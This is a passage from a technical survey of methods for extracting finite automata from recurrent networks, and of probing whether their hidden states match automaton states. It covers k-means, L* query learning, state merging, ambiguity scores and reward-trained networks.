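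It is more reassuring if the extracted automaton stays the same as the grid becomes finer. Giles and colleagues followed a network with four units while it learned the language of strings that don't contain 000. The number of states in the extracted automaton rose and then fell during training. Once the network had learned the language, finer grids (larger q) still gave more states, but minimisation always reduced them to four.

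Grid cells are aligned with the axes of individual units, and they don't always separate accepting states from rejecting ones. In these networks, one hidden unit serves as the output, and the network accepts when that unit's activation is above ½. If q is even, ½ is a cell boundary, so no cell contains both kinds of state. If q is odd, ½ falls inside the middle interval, which therefore contains both.

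The method's main weakness is the number of cells. Weiss and colleagues tried q = 2 on networks with at least 50 units, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells or more. The search was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds, often with more than 60,000 states, and the partial automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000. On the strings they did cover, the automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues point out that this may only mean that each hidden state was in its own cell.

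### K-means clustering

K-means avoids the rapid growth in the number of cells by fixing the number of groups, K, in advance. It picks K centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The method uses only distances between hidden states, not the decision regions, so a group can contain both accepting and rejecting states.

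Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this method on Tomita's seven languages. For each group and symbol, they kept the most frequent transition. They trained ten networks per language, each from a different random starting hidden state, and ran the extraction with every K from 3 to 15. Averaged across the languages, 75% of the 130 extractions per language gave an automaton with no errors on test strings of up to 15 symbols. The rate ranged from 50% for the third language to 100% for the first.

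Some of the failures with K = 3 were unavoidable. The automata had to reproduce the sample's exclusion of strings shorter than three symbols, and with this restriction the third, fourth and seventh languages needed 6, 5 and 7 states. When K is too small, k-means merges groups that have different successors, and the network seems nondeterministic. When K is larger than necessary, most of the extra groups contain a few outliers and minimisation removes them, so a K that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

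Wang and colleagues conclude that the random starting states made little difference if K was large enough. Their finding does not address Kolen's objection, which is about nearby hidden states that move apart within a single trained network.

### Splitting by outputs and transitions

Henrik Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx changes the grouping when it finds a conflict. It starts with all hidden states in one group. In each round, it fits boundaries in the hidden-state space to separate members of a group that have different outputs. If the outputs in a group agree but the successors differ, it separates the members by successor, using the symbol whose successor is most uncertain. It then merges groups that seem equivalent and stops when no conflicts remain.

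This is partition refinement applied to a sample. The first splits come from the network's outputs and later ones from its behaviour. Distances are used only to place the boundaries. An earlier version of the algorithm worked on networks with about 1,000 units, which is far too many to divide with a grid.

Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, adapted the algorithm to produce Moore machines. They applied it to an echo state network, a recurrent network in which the recurrent weights stay random and only the later layers are trained. The network had 1,000 recurrent units and predicted the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar with a 30-word vocabulary. The output was the class of the most strongly predicted word: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence.

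After one round, the machine had five states, one for each output. One state covered the cases where the network had just read a noun and predicted "that". When "that" followed, the network predicted a singular verb in some of these cases and a plural verb in others. The next round therefore split the state in two, roughly by whether the noun was singular or plural. The network had to store this distinction even though its current output did not show it.

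The later machines were less informative. They grew over the algorithm's 38 rounds until they were very hard to read, and some splits were based on very little data because the sample had only 200 sentences. Jacobsson and colleagues suggest choosing an earlier machine when readability matters more than exact agreement. *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, by Frank and Jacobsson, also used automaton extraction to analyse networks of this kind.

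Missing transitions cause a further problem when the algorithm merges states. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 have the same output, and reading *a* leads from state 1 to an accepting state and from state 3 to a rejecting one, but the network never reads *a* in state 2 in the sample. The sample then doesn't distinguish state 2 from either of the others, even though states 1 and 3 differ. Future-equivalence is transitive when the information is complete, but having no observed difference is not a transitive relation. Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three states in such cases in their experiment and relied on later rounds to split them again.

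### Query learning

Weiss and colleagues build the automaton from the network's behaviour alone and use the hidden states only to search for errors in it. Their method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs two kinds of information: whether the language contains a given string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct, with a counterexample if it is not.

L* keeps a table in which rows are strings and columns are continuations. For the language without bb, part of the final table looks like this:

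| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept |
| a | accept | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| bb | reject | reject |

Strings with identical rows share a state. At first the table has only the column "followed by nothing", in which ε, a and b have the same entry, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. After the counterexample bb, L* adds the column "followed by b". The table then has three different rows, one for each state of the minimal automaton. The columns are a finite subset of the continuations in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

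*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers and explains why queries help. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, but with membership and equivalence queries, L* takes time polynomial in the number of states.

It is easy to find out whether the network accepts a string: we run it. Checking a whole automaton is the hard part, so Weiss and colleagues approximate this check with a second automaton, made from a partition of the hidden-state space. The partition starts as a single cell, and the first split divides it along as many as ten coordinates. Suppose two strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. That automaton is minimal, so some continuation w separates the two states. The method then runs the network on uw and vw, with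 two possible results:

- The network disagrees with the proposed automaton on one of the strings. That string is a counterexample for L*.
- The network agrees with the proposed automaton on both. The hidden states after u and v are then not future-equivalent, and the method splits the cell with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between them.

Every counterexample is a string that the network and the automaton classify differently, so a bad partition cannot add unnecessary states to the automaton. But it can end the search too early if both automata are wrong in the same way. This happened with one LSTM, where the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

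The method otherwise worked well on networks that had learned a regular language. For each Tomita language, it extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds from a network with 100 units per layer. Weiss and colleagues also trained nine networks on random 10-state languages with three symbols. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8% at all tested lengths up to 1,000. The method recovered exactly the intended language for 36 of a larger set of 54 networks.

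The method is slow when the network has not learned a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found strings without an @ sign that the network accepted. After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next step ran out of time.

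The partition is a better source of counterexamples than random strings. For networks trained on balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton recognises, the method found automata that were correct up to eight levels of nesting. Automata found by testing random strings instead were correct up to two or three levels. K-means with up to 100 groups produced automata that came close to three levels but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

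### Merging a prefix tree

One can also start with the finest grouping and merge groups instead of splitting large ones. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sample strings, including the full strings. They merge two states if the network gives both the same output and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 1 − κ.

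The main parameter to choose is κ. For the language of repetitions of ab, setting κ to 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the merged automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states.

As the weights of a tanh network grow, its hidden states approach vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. With 100 units, two such vectors that differ in one entry have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a value near 0.01, which sets the similarity threshold at about 0.99, keeps them apart. In a network far from this limit, the threshold may not separate different states.

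The output condition compares only current outputs, so it doesn't prevent conflicts. For the language of strings without bb, it allows the states for a and b to merge if their hidden vectors are similar enough. The merged automaton is then nondeterministic and accepts bb, even if the sample included bb as a rejected string. Merrill and Tsilivis say that the condition preserves the classification of the sample, but this is true only if the angle test prevents such merges.

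The experiments used 300 strings of length 10 from each Tomita language and tested the extracted automata on strings of up to 50 symbols. The method found the correct automaton every time for the first six languages. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.62% accuracy. K-means with 20 groups also succeeded on the first six, but its accuracy on the seventh was only 57.35%.

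### Why the right answers are not enough

An extracted automaton can match the intended language without matching the network. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognize strings that do not contain 000. After 40 to 70 passes through the data, the networks classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly. On strings of length 200, however, their accuracy was below 1%, while that of the extracted automata was 100%. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of this length avoid 000, so the networks must have accepted nearly all the strings they should have rejected. The automata therefore disagreed with the networks on more than 99% of the long strings.

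The same imbalance can make a wrong automaton look accurate. Wang and colleagues extracted incorrect automata for the third and fourth languages, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on short strings. These automata made fewer errors on longer strings because a larger share of those strings should be rejected. For the language of strings without 000, an automaton that rejects everything would be almost 100% accurate on strings of length 200.

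Even perfect fidelity leaves the arrangement of the hidden states open. Consider a network for parity with hidden state (p, t) that starts at (0, 0) and outputs p. On reading the symbol a, it computes

p' = the remainder of p + a when divided by 2,  t' = t/10 + 9a.

The output is always correct, and the number t never affects it. But the digits of t record the input, so the network has infinitely many reachable hidden states. After 101, for example, t is 9.09. L* uses only the network's outputs, so it finds the two-state parity automaton, just as it would for the network with three hidden states.

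K-means with K = 2 instead separates the hidden states by the last symbol, because t lies between 9 and 10 after a 1 and between 0 and 1 after a 0, while p varies by only 1. No transitions conflict, because the next symbol alone determines the next cluster. But each cluster contains hidden states with both outputs, and a majority vote produces an automaton that outputs the last symbol. This automaton is correct for half of all strings of any length above one.

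The network thus behaves exactly like the parity automaton, but its clusters do not correspond to the automaton's states. A simple decoder can still recover parity from p, so whether the network is "organised like the automaton" depends on whether we mean its clusters or what such a decoder can recover. Extracting an automaton with perfect fidelity does not show whether the clusters match the states or whether a simple decoder can recover them.

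Minimisation hides differences of this kind. Giles and colleagues found that the automata they extracted all seemed different before minimisation, even when they had the same number of states, but many were identical afterwards. The minimal automaton describes what these networks had in common, but minimisation removes some information about how each network stored it.

### Inputs from an infinite alphabet

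The methods described so far need a finite alphabet, so that every state has a finite list of transitions. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extend state merging to networks that read real numbers or vectors. They label each transition with an interval instead of a symbol, or with one interval per coordinate for vectors.

The user first divides the possible inputs into finitely many classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The prefix tree has at most one transition per class from each state. For example, if four sample sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, the tree has a single first transition, which covers the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Each state also stores a box containing the hidden states of all sequences that reach it. The algorithm then merges states with the same output if the centres of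 their boxes point in similar directions.

This method has its own test for whether the input classes are too coarse. They fail if two sequences have numbers from the same classes at every step but the network gives them different outputs, and the user must then try finer classes. An automaton that passes the test accepts every sample sequence that the network accepts. It may also accept sequences that the network rejects, because intervals and merges both add sequences that were not in the sample. If the sample is too small, the automaton can also reject sequences that the network accepts, because it has no transition for a number outside every observed interval.

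Slimi and colleagues tested the method on Tomita's seven languages and on versions in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. In their corrected results, the extracted automata had 100% fidelity on all fourteen languages, and each language's automaton had the same number of states in both versions. But the new languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so sorting the inputs into two classes turns them back into Tomita's. The experiment shows that the method works when the right classes are known, but it is a weaker test of whether one could find them for a network with real-world inputs.

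### Networks trained for extraction

If the aim is to get a good automaton rather than to explain an existing network, one can train the network to make extraction easier. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* does this for transducers, which are automata that write output symbols as they read input symbols. The tasks are inflecting words, converting spelling to pronunciation, and modernising historical spellings.

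The method first aligns the input and output symbols of each training pair. An Elman network then learns to predict the next piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol, as a transducer does. The training loss penalizes the spectral norm of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) so that hidden states settle near fixed points. Too strong a penalty could make every update shrink all distances between hidden states by a fixed factor, and the network would gradually forget its early input.

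K-means then groups the hidden states. If a group has several frequent successors on the same symbol, a classifier splits it, as in the method of Weiss and colleagues. Rare conflicting transitions are deleted instead. The sample includes artificial strings as well as training words, because a transducer has no output for a string that requires a missing transition. Leaving out the artificial strings lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation datasets.

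On inflection, the extracted transducers had a median accuracy of 80% across 22 languages. Handwritten transducers, which took about forty hours each to write, had a median of 95%. The extracted transducers matched the handwritten ones in Cebuano and Tajik. They outperformed OSTIA, a standard state-merging algorithm that uses no neural network, and a variant of it in every language except Swahili.

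The other tasks were harder. Accuracy on pronunciation ranged from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian, but was still better than OSTIA's for all 15 languages. On historical spelling, the method beat both versions of OSTIA in four of seven languages. One cause of errors is that the network reads from left to right and must produce an output before reading what follows. For example, c sounds different in "cat" and "cent" because of the letter after it, which the network has not yet read.

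The evidence that special training helps is mixed. On the datasets where the experiment compared training objectives, predicting the output in this way had no clear advantage over classifying strings as correct or incorrect, or over predicting the next pair of symbols. The extracted transducers are also much larger than the handwritten ones. For Cebuano, both have an accuracy of 86.5%, but the extracted transducer has 280 states and the handwritten one has 30. Minimisation does not remove some of the extra states because it treats each input-output pair as a single symbol, so two states that produce the same final output but write it at different moments remain separate.

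## Measuring whether hidden states match automaton states

If we know the minimal automaton for a task, we can compare its states with a network's hidden states. We run both on the same strings and, after every symbol, label the hidden state with the automaton's current state. We can then train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. Or we can cluster the hidden states without using the labels and check whether all the hidden states in each cluster have the same label.

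### A probe draws its own regions

A linear probe for an automaton with m states computes m linear functions of the hidden state, one for each automaton state, and predicts the automaton state with the largest value. This is the same calculation as an argmax readout with m classes, so the probe's regions are also convex polyhedra. But researchers fit the probe after training the network, and the network never uses the probe's regions. A network that recognises strings whose length is a multiple of 100 has two decision regions, while a probe for its automaton states has 100. In Anselmi's binary adder, the line Z = 0.1 separates the two carries and crosses the readout line Y = 0. A probe for the carry would have a similar boundary.

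A probe can succeed partly because of what the readout already does. If a network with a linear readout classifies every sampled string correctly, the readout separates the hidden states for accepting automaton states from those for rejecting ones. The parity automaton has only one accepting and one rejecting state, so a perfect probe for parity shows nothing beyond the correct outputs. A probe gives new information only about whether the hidden states distinguish automaton states with the same output.

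A linear probe can also fail on a network that makes no mistakes, because the hidden states in a future-equivalence group may form a curved region or several separate pieces. Suppose a network stores two bits in two units, and the automaton state depends on whether the bits are equal. The equal pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are opposite corners of a square, and no line separates them from the other two corners.

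### Single states or groups of states

Michalenko and colleagues ran the probe test on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They trained one network per language on 1,000 strings, half of them accepted. To make rejected strings, they either swapped characters in an accepted string until the automaton rejected it or shuffled the whole string.

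They then measured decoding accuracy, the average share of steps at which a decoder predicts the correct automaton state. For single automaton states, it was "in general not very high" and fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders were not significantly better than linear ones. Even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than should have been enough never fitted its training data perfectly.

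The decoders recovered groups of automaton states more accurately than individual states. Michalenko and colleagues tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that raised decoding accuracy most, and repeated the process. Merging always makes decoding easier, since a decoder with only one group to choose from is always right. They therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which took more steps to reach 90% accuracy.

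Many of the mergers had a simple interpretation. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined states that match the letters a to d in different parts of the address. In a language of dates, mergers tended to join states for the same position in the string.

Michalenko and colleagues conclude that the networks learned an abstraction of the minimal automaton. But a network that merged two states of a minimal automaton would misclassify some strings. Either the networks made such errors, or their hidden states preserved a distinction that the decoders missed. Errors are plausible, since the email network that Weiss and colleagues studied accepted strings without an @ sign.

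Michalenko and colleagues also measured "transitional accuracy", because high decoding accuracy alone does not show that the groups behave like states. They decoded a hidden state, applied the automaton's transition to the result, and checked whether this gave the same group as decoding the network's next hidden state. This accuracy was also high after a few mergers. However, the merged machine is usually nondeterministic and accepts every string in the original language and possibly others.

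### The ambiguity score

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, tested probes and clusterings on 1,950 networks trained on 59 regular and 15 context-free languages. Most of the regular languages came from random DFAs and Moore machines with up to 12 states. The networks were LSTMs, the related GRUs, and Elman networks with tanh or ReLU units. The researchers trained each network on 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols until it made no errors on 2,000 other strings for three passes in a row.

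They score a clustering by how mixed its clusters are. Suppose a cluster contains n hidden states, of which n_q have the label q, and the automaton has m states. The cluster's ambiguity is

−Σ (n_q/n) log_m (n_q/n),

where the sum runs over the labels that occur in the cluster. It is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if all m labels are equally common. The weighted ambiguity of a clustering is the average over its clusters, with each cluster weighted by its size.

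For the language of strings without bb, the 15 strings of up to three symbols lead to state 1 seven times, to state 2 four times and to state 3 four times. If we cluster the hidden states by output, the accepting cluster has seven states labelled 1 and four labelled 2. Its ambiguity is

−(7/11) log₃(7/11) − (4/11) log₃(4/11) = 0.60.

The rejecting cluster has ambiguity 0, so the weighted ambiguity is (11/15) × 0.60 = 0.44. Splitting the accepting cluster correctly reduces this to 0. Putting each of the 15 hidden states in its own cluster also gives 0, because the score penalises merging different automaton states but not splitting one state into many.

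### Results for regular languages

The table shows how often each method achieved an ambiguity of 0 on the 1,350 regular-language networks with at least 80% accuracy. Here n is the number of automaton states. Mean shift clusters the vectors around peaks in their density, and a smaller bandwidth makes it find more peaks.

| Method | Average number of clusters or classes | Perfect results |
|---|---|---|
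| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 8 | 1,235 |
| K-means, n clusters | 8.5 | 49 |
| K-means, 2n clusters | 16 | 209 |
| K-means, 4n clusters | 33 | 432 |
| K-means, 8n clusters | 67 | 783 |
| Mean shift, ¼ of the default bandwidth | 136 | 1,296 |
| Mean shift, ⅛ of the default bandwidth | 391 | 1,331 |

The probe separated the sampled hidden states perfectly in 91% of the networks, but k-means with n clusters, one per automaton state, almost never did. Even its 49 successes are doubtful, because k-means with n − 1 clusters was also perfect 42 times. That is possible only if the sample contained fewer than n automaton states.

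The probe has an advantage over k-means because it is trained on the labels. It can assign several clusters to the same automaton state, whereas k-means groups hidden states only by distance. K-means improves with larger K, which suggests that many networks represent one automaton state by several clusters (a later section discusses why). With 8n clusters, the weighted ambiguity averaged 0.018, but it was 0.67 in the worst case.

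Mean shift gave perfect results most often, 1,331 times, but it also found 391 clusters on average and up to 1,448. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of each sample, or about 2,500 vectors, so an average clustering had about six vectors per cluster and the most fragmented had fewer than two. Clusters this small rarely mix vectors from different automaton states, whether or not the network organises its hidden states like the automaton. Muškardin and colleagues also say that the number of clusters weakens this result.

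Among the architectures, GRUs had the least ambiguous clusters, and Elman networks with ReLU units had the most ambiguous. This may be because tanh units can settle near their limits of −1 and 1, while ReLU units have no upper limit.

The probe's success is less impressive than it seems because the hidden states have so many dimensions. In n dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of n + 1 points in general position. Muškardin and colleagues gave each layer of their networks at least as many units as the automaton had transitions. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), describes a hand-built network of this size whose hidden states form one tight cluster per transition. If trained networks also form about that many tight clusters, a linear probe could separate them under almost any labelling,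 including a wrong one. The 10,000 or so vectors in each sample would not prevent this, because most would be near-copies of one another.

One can test a probe by giving each cluster a random label and fitting the probe again. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states match the automaton's states. Probing researchers call this test a control task and the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

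The probe's high success rate also seems to conflict with the low decoding accuracy that Michalenko and colleagues found. Training may explain much of the difference, since their networks saw one fiftieth as many strings. Among the regular-language networks of Muškardin and colleagues, weighted ambiguity correlated with accuracy at −0.802, so less accurate networks tended to have more mixed clusters. Ambiguity also fell during training as accuracy rose.

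### Results for context-free languages

Recognising a context-free language may require unlimited memory. Muškardin and colleagues used context-free languages that a deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise, such as variants of balanced brackets. This automaton has a finite set of locations and a stack that can grow without limit. The researchers labelled the hidden states in three ways: by location only, by location and stack height, and by location and top stack symbol.

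All 600 networks were more than 80% accurate, but few had separable states. Logistic regression separated the labels perfectly in 43 networks with the first labelling, 30 with the second and 35 with the third. K-means with eight times as many clusters as labels did so in at most 16, and its average weighted ambiguity was between 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.018 for regular languages. The correlation between ambiguity and accuracy was −0.012, though the limited range of accuracies made a correlation harder to detect.

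Muškardin and colleagues take this as strong evidence against relying on clusters for more complex languages. But the networks may still have kept track of the stack. Two hidden states with the same location but different stacks generally require different outputs later, so it is useful for a network to represent them differently. The labels leave out some of these differences, and a linear boundary need not match the labels.

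A linear probe can still do well on a single non-regular task. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of a network that predicts whether a behaviour meets a formal specification. On held-out data, the probes recovered the automaton state with about 99.6% accuracy for two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. For the non-regular task, a grid-world task based on strings of n a's followed by n b's, accuracy averaged 94.1% but varied much more, with a spread of 10.3 percentage points.

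### Testing the same distinctions through behaviour

A network's outputs can also show which histories it treats as equivalent. It may accept a continuation after one string but not after an equivalent one, or it may treat inequivalent strings as the same. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* introduces a measure for each failure, calling the first a compression error and the second a distinction error.

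In the language of strings that don't contain bb, the strings a and ba lead to the same automaton state. A model that accepts some continuation after a but not after ba makes a compression error. A model that accepts b as the next symbol after both a and b makes a distinction error.

The measures use three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Compression precision is the share of equivalent pairs for which the test finds no difference between the continuations that the model accepts.
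- Distinction recall is the average share of the shortest separating continuations that the model also uses to separate two inequivalent strings.
- Distinction precision is the average share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

Checking only the next symbol can miss both kinds of failure. For example, in one game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. If a model always gives all seven columns equal probability, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. But its distinction recall is 0, because its output is the same for every position.

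The main experiment used transformers trained on directions for Manhattan taxi routes. The automaton's state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and a linear probe predicted the current intersection.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
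| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three trained models almost always predicted a legal next turn. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed to treat equivalent routes alike in half the cases. This second measure, compression precision, was 1.00 when continuations were limited to one turn, so the errors appear only over longer continuations, which future-equivalence tests and output-equivalence does not.

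Compression precision is a strict score. The test samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair fails if the model allows even one turn after one route but not the other. If continuations average 50 turns, each pair gets 1,500 checks, and an independent error rate of one in 2,000 would make about half the pairs fail. A model can therefore score 0.50 and still be right nearly all the time.

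A test with detours showed which models had serious problems. At each step, the test had a 10% chance of replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8% for the model trained on shortest paths, while the model trained on random walks still produced valid routes every time.

### Which distinctions carry over to new tasks

A probe may be able to recover several different labellings from the same hidden states, and then it cannot show which one the network uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested how a trained network generalises. They gave each automaton state a random output, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few examples of this new task. They repeated this many times with different random outputs and checked whether the network usually gave the same answer for strings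 that lead to the same state and different answers for strings that lead to different states.

One of their tasks was a walk along a line of five positions, with the symbols "left", "right" and "stay". The table shows scores for untrained networks and for networks that had learned to predict legal moves, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
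|---|---|---|
| Elman network, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Elman network, trained | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The untrained networks already scored at least 0.72 on distinguishing states. Training mainly improved how well the networks treated equivalent strings alike. On the board game Othello, training lowered the Elman network's score for distinguishing states from 0.99 to 0.80 but raised its score for treating equivalent strings alike from 0.23 to 0.63.

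The trained networks' top predictions were always legal on the five-position line, but their answers on the new tasks did not fully follow the five states. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks' generalisation was biased towards coarser groups, with more similar answers for different states that allowed the same next symbols. The three inner positions, for example, are output-equivalent because they all allow every symbol. They are not future-equivalent, since three more steps to the right are legal from position 2 but only one from position 4.

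### Networks trained by reward

The networks described so far learned from labelled strings or next symbols. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied networks whose only training signal was a reward at the end of each string. At each step, either the network chose the next symbol or the symbol was drawn at random, each with probability ½. The network saw all the symbols but not the automaton's state, and received a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state.

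Allchin compared two numbers: the network's reward as a share of the best achievable reward, and how well a linear probe recovered the automaton state. The second needs a correction, because a probe can look accurate just by naming the most common state. If the probe's accuracy is A and the most common state occurs in a share B of the steps, its recovery is

(A − B)/(1 − B).

For example, a probe with 70% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5 if the most common state occurs 40% of the time. Allchin counted anything below 0.5 as a failure.

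The main experiment used GRUs on 153 random automata with three to seven states. Of these, 103 were what Allchin calls permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same successor. The parity automaton is one, but the automaton for strings without bb is not, because reading b leads to state 3 from both state 2 and state 3. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50.

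GRUs trained directly on the state labels learned the states almost perfectly, so the failures were not due to a lack of capacity. Allchin suggests that the reward provides too little information about early choices. In parity, a single later random symbol makes even and odd totals equally likely, so the expected reward no longer depends on the network's earlier choices.

Most of the failing networks also earned little reward. Networks averaged at least 85% of the best reward on only two of the 106 failing automata, so the study gives few examples of networks succeeding without tracking the state. It gives clearer evidence that a network can track the state without succeeding. On the task of ending with 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the network earned only 41% of the best reward.

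Several checks support these counts. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. Because a network that steers the automaton may visit some states much more often than others, Allchin also probed the networks on random strings. There, 102 of the original failures remained and ten new ones appeared. Some of the random automata were not minimal, so ignoring differences between redundant states might have counted against a network. Merging states that were interchangeable for optimal play changed none of the classifications.

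### Untrained networks, longer strings and interventions

Comparing a probe with one fitted to an untrained network is especially important when the automaton's state depends only on the last few symbols. A recurrent network with random weights often retains traces of recent input, as the echo state network in the previous section did, so a probe may find the state even if training contributed nothing. This is less likely for parity, which depends on every symbol since the start.

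Probes and clusters should also be tested on longer strings than those used to fit them. A probe fitted only to short strings would have missed the drift that Tiňo and colleagues found when their network read the symbol *a* many times in a row. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols if the network's accuracy also stayed constant.

In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state and observe what the network does next. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, the experimenters started networks from hidden states inside one of their clusters, added Gaussian noise and let them read every possible string of five symbols. In the example for Tomita's third language, the hidden states returned to the cluster centres within a few steps. This is evidence that the clusters are stable, but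 it doesn't test whether a direction found by a probe affects the output.

In the parity network with hidden state (p, t) from the previous section, a linear probe can read the last symbol from t perfectly, but changing t never changes an output. To reveal this, an intervention has to change only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. Replacing the whole hidden state would not reveal it, because a recurrent network's future outputs always depend only on its current hidden state and the remaining symbols.

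Allchin moved hidden states along the direction that a probe associated with a different automaton state. In seven networks trained with an additional prediction task, this changed the chosen symbol to the one expected for the new state in 32% to 68% of cases. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction did so in at most 21%. On the task of ending with 101, the rate for five networks trained only by reward ranged from 4% to 47%, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. In two of the five, the probe's direction worked no better than a random one, although a probe could decode the automaton state on this task.

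## Why trained networks keep more states than the task needs

In the networks of Muškardin and colleagues, one automaton state often corresponded to several clusters of hidden states. The training loss depends only on outputs, so making two future-equivalent hidden states identical does not by itself lower it. Training nevertheless merges some such states, which is more surprising than the fact that it leaves others separate.

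### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe followed this merging in a parity network with one layer of 100 ReLU units and a linear readout. They trained it on all strings of up to 10 symbols, using stochastic gradient descent on the squared error without regularisation. At each stage of training they extracted an automaton, counting two hidden vectors as the same state if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

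At first the small initial weights gave many strings almost the same hidden state, so the automaton had few states and random outputs. As the network learned, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, 2,047 counting the empty string. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the error on longer strings fell suddenly at all lengths at once. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the states did not merge simply because they all shrank together.

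Merging hidden states can make a network correct on strings of any length. Suppose the network gives the correct parity for all strings of up to 10 symbols, and its hidden state after any 10 symbols equals its hidden state after some shorter string. Equal hidden states give equal outputs, so the two strings have the same parity. Adding the same symbol to both strings keeps their parities equal and leads to the same hidden state. The shorter string still has at most 10 symbols, so the network's output is correct for both. Repeating the argument extends this to every length.

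A learned automaton can be finite and still be wrong on long strings. For example, it could track parity for ten symbols and then output 0 forever. Van Rossem and Saxe say that a finite learned automaton must be correct if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. Parity needs only 2 states, so the automaton in the example meets this condition but still fails on some strings longer than ten symbols. The bound on refinement rounds shows that training data with all strings up to length M + m − 2 are enough, where M is the number of states in the learned automaton, including redundant ones, and m is the number in the task's automaton.

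The argument also assumes that merged vectors are exactly equal, whereas the extraction only requires them to be close. Kolen's example showed that nearby hidden states can separate later. The network's accuracy on strings of 10,000 symbols is evidence that this did not happen here.

### Why nearby hidden states merge

Suppose two strings have the same correct output now and after every continuation, and the network already gives the correct outputs for one of them. Because the network's functions are continuous, moving the other string's hidden state towards that string's hidden state also moves its output towards the correct value. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two hidden states together. It can also leave them apart and change the later computation so that both give the same output.

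Van Rossem and Saxe model the competition between these two changes. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hidden states after two strings, and let δ = h₂ − h₁. Suppose the training data contain N continuations of each string, the same N for both. For continuation i, the model approximates the network's eventual output by a linear function around the midpoint of h₁ and h₂:

output from h₁ ≈ ȳᵢ − ½Dᵢδ,  output from h₂ ≈ ȳᵢ + ½Dᵢδ.

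Here ȳᵢ is the output from the midpoint, and the matrix Dᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to the hidden state. The difference between the two predictions is pᵢ = Dᵢδ, and the difference between the two correct outputs is qᵢ.

The model lets gradient descent adjust the hidden states, midpoint outputs and slopes directly, instead of through the network's weights. It also assumes that the two hidden states only move along the line between them. Two quantities then describe the competition:

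- |δ|², the squared distance between the hidden states
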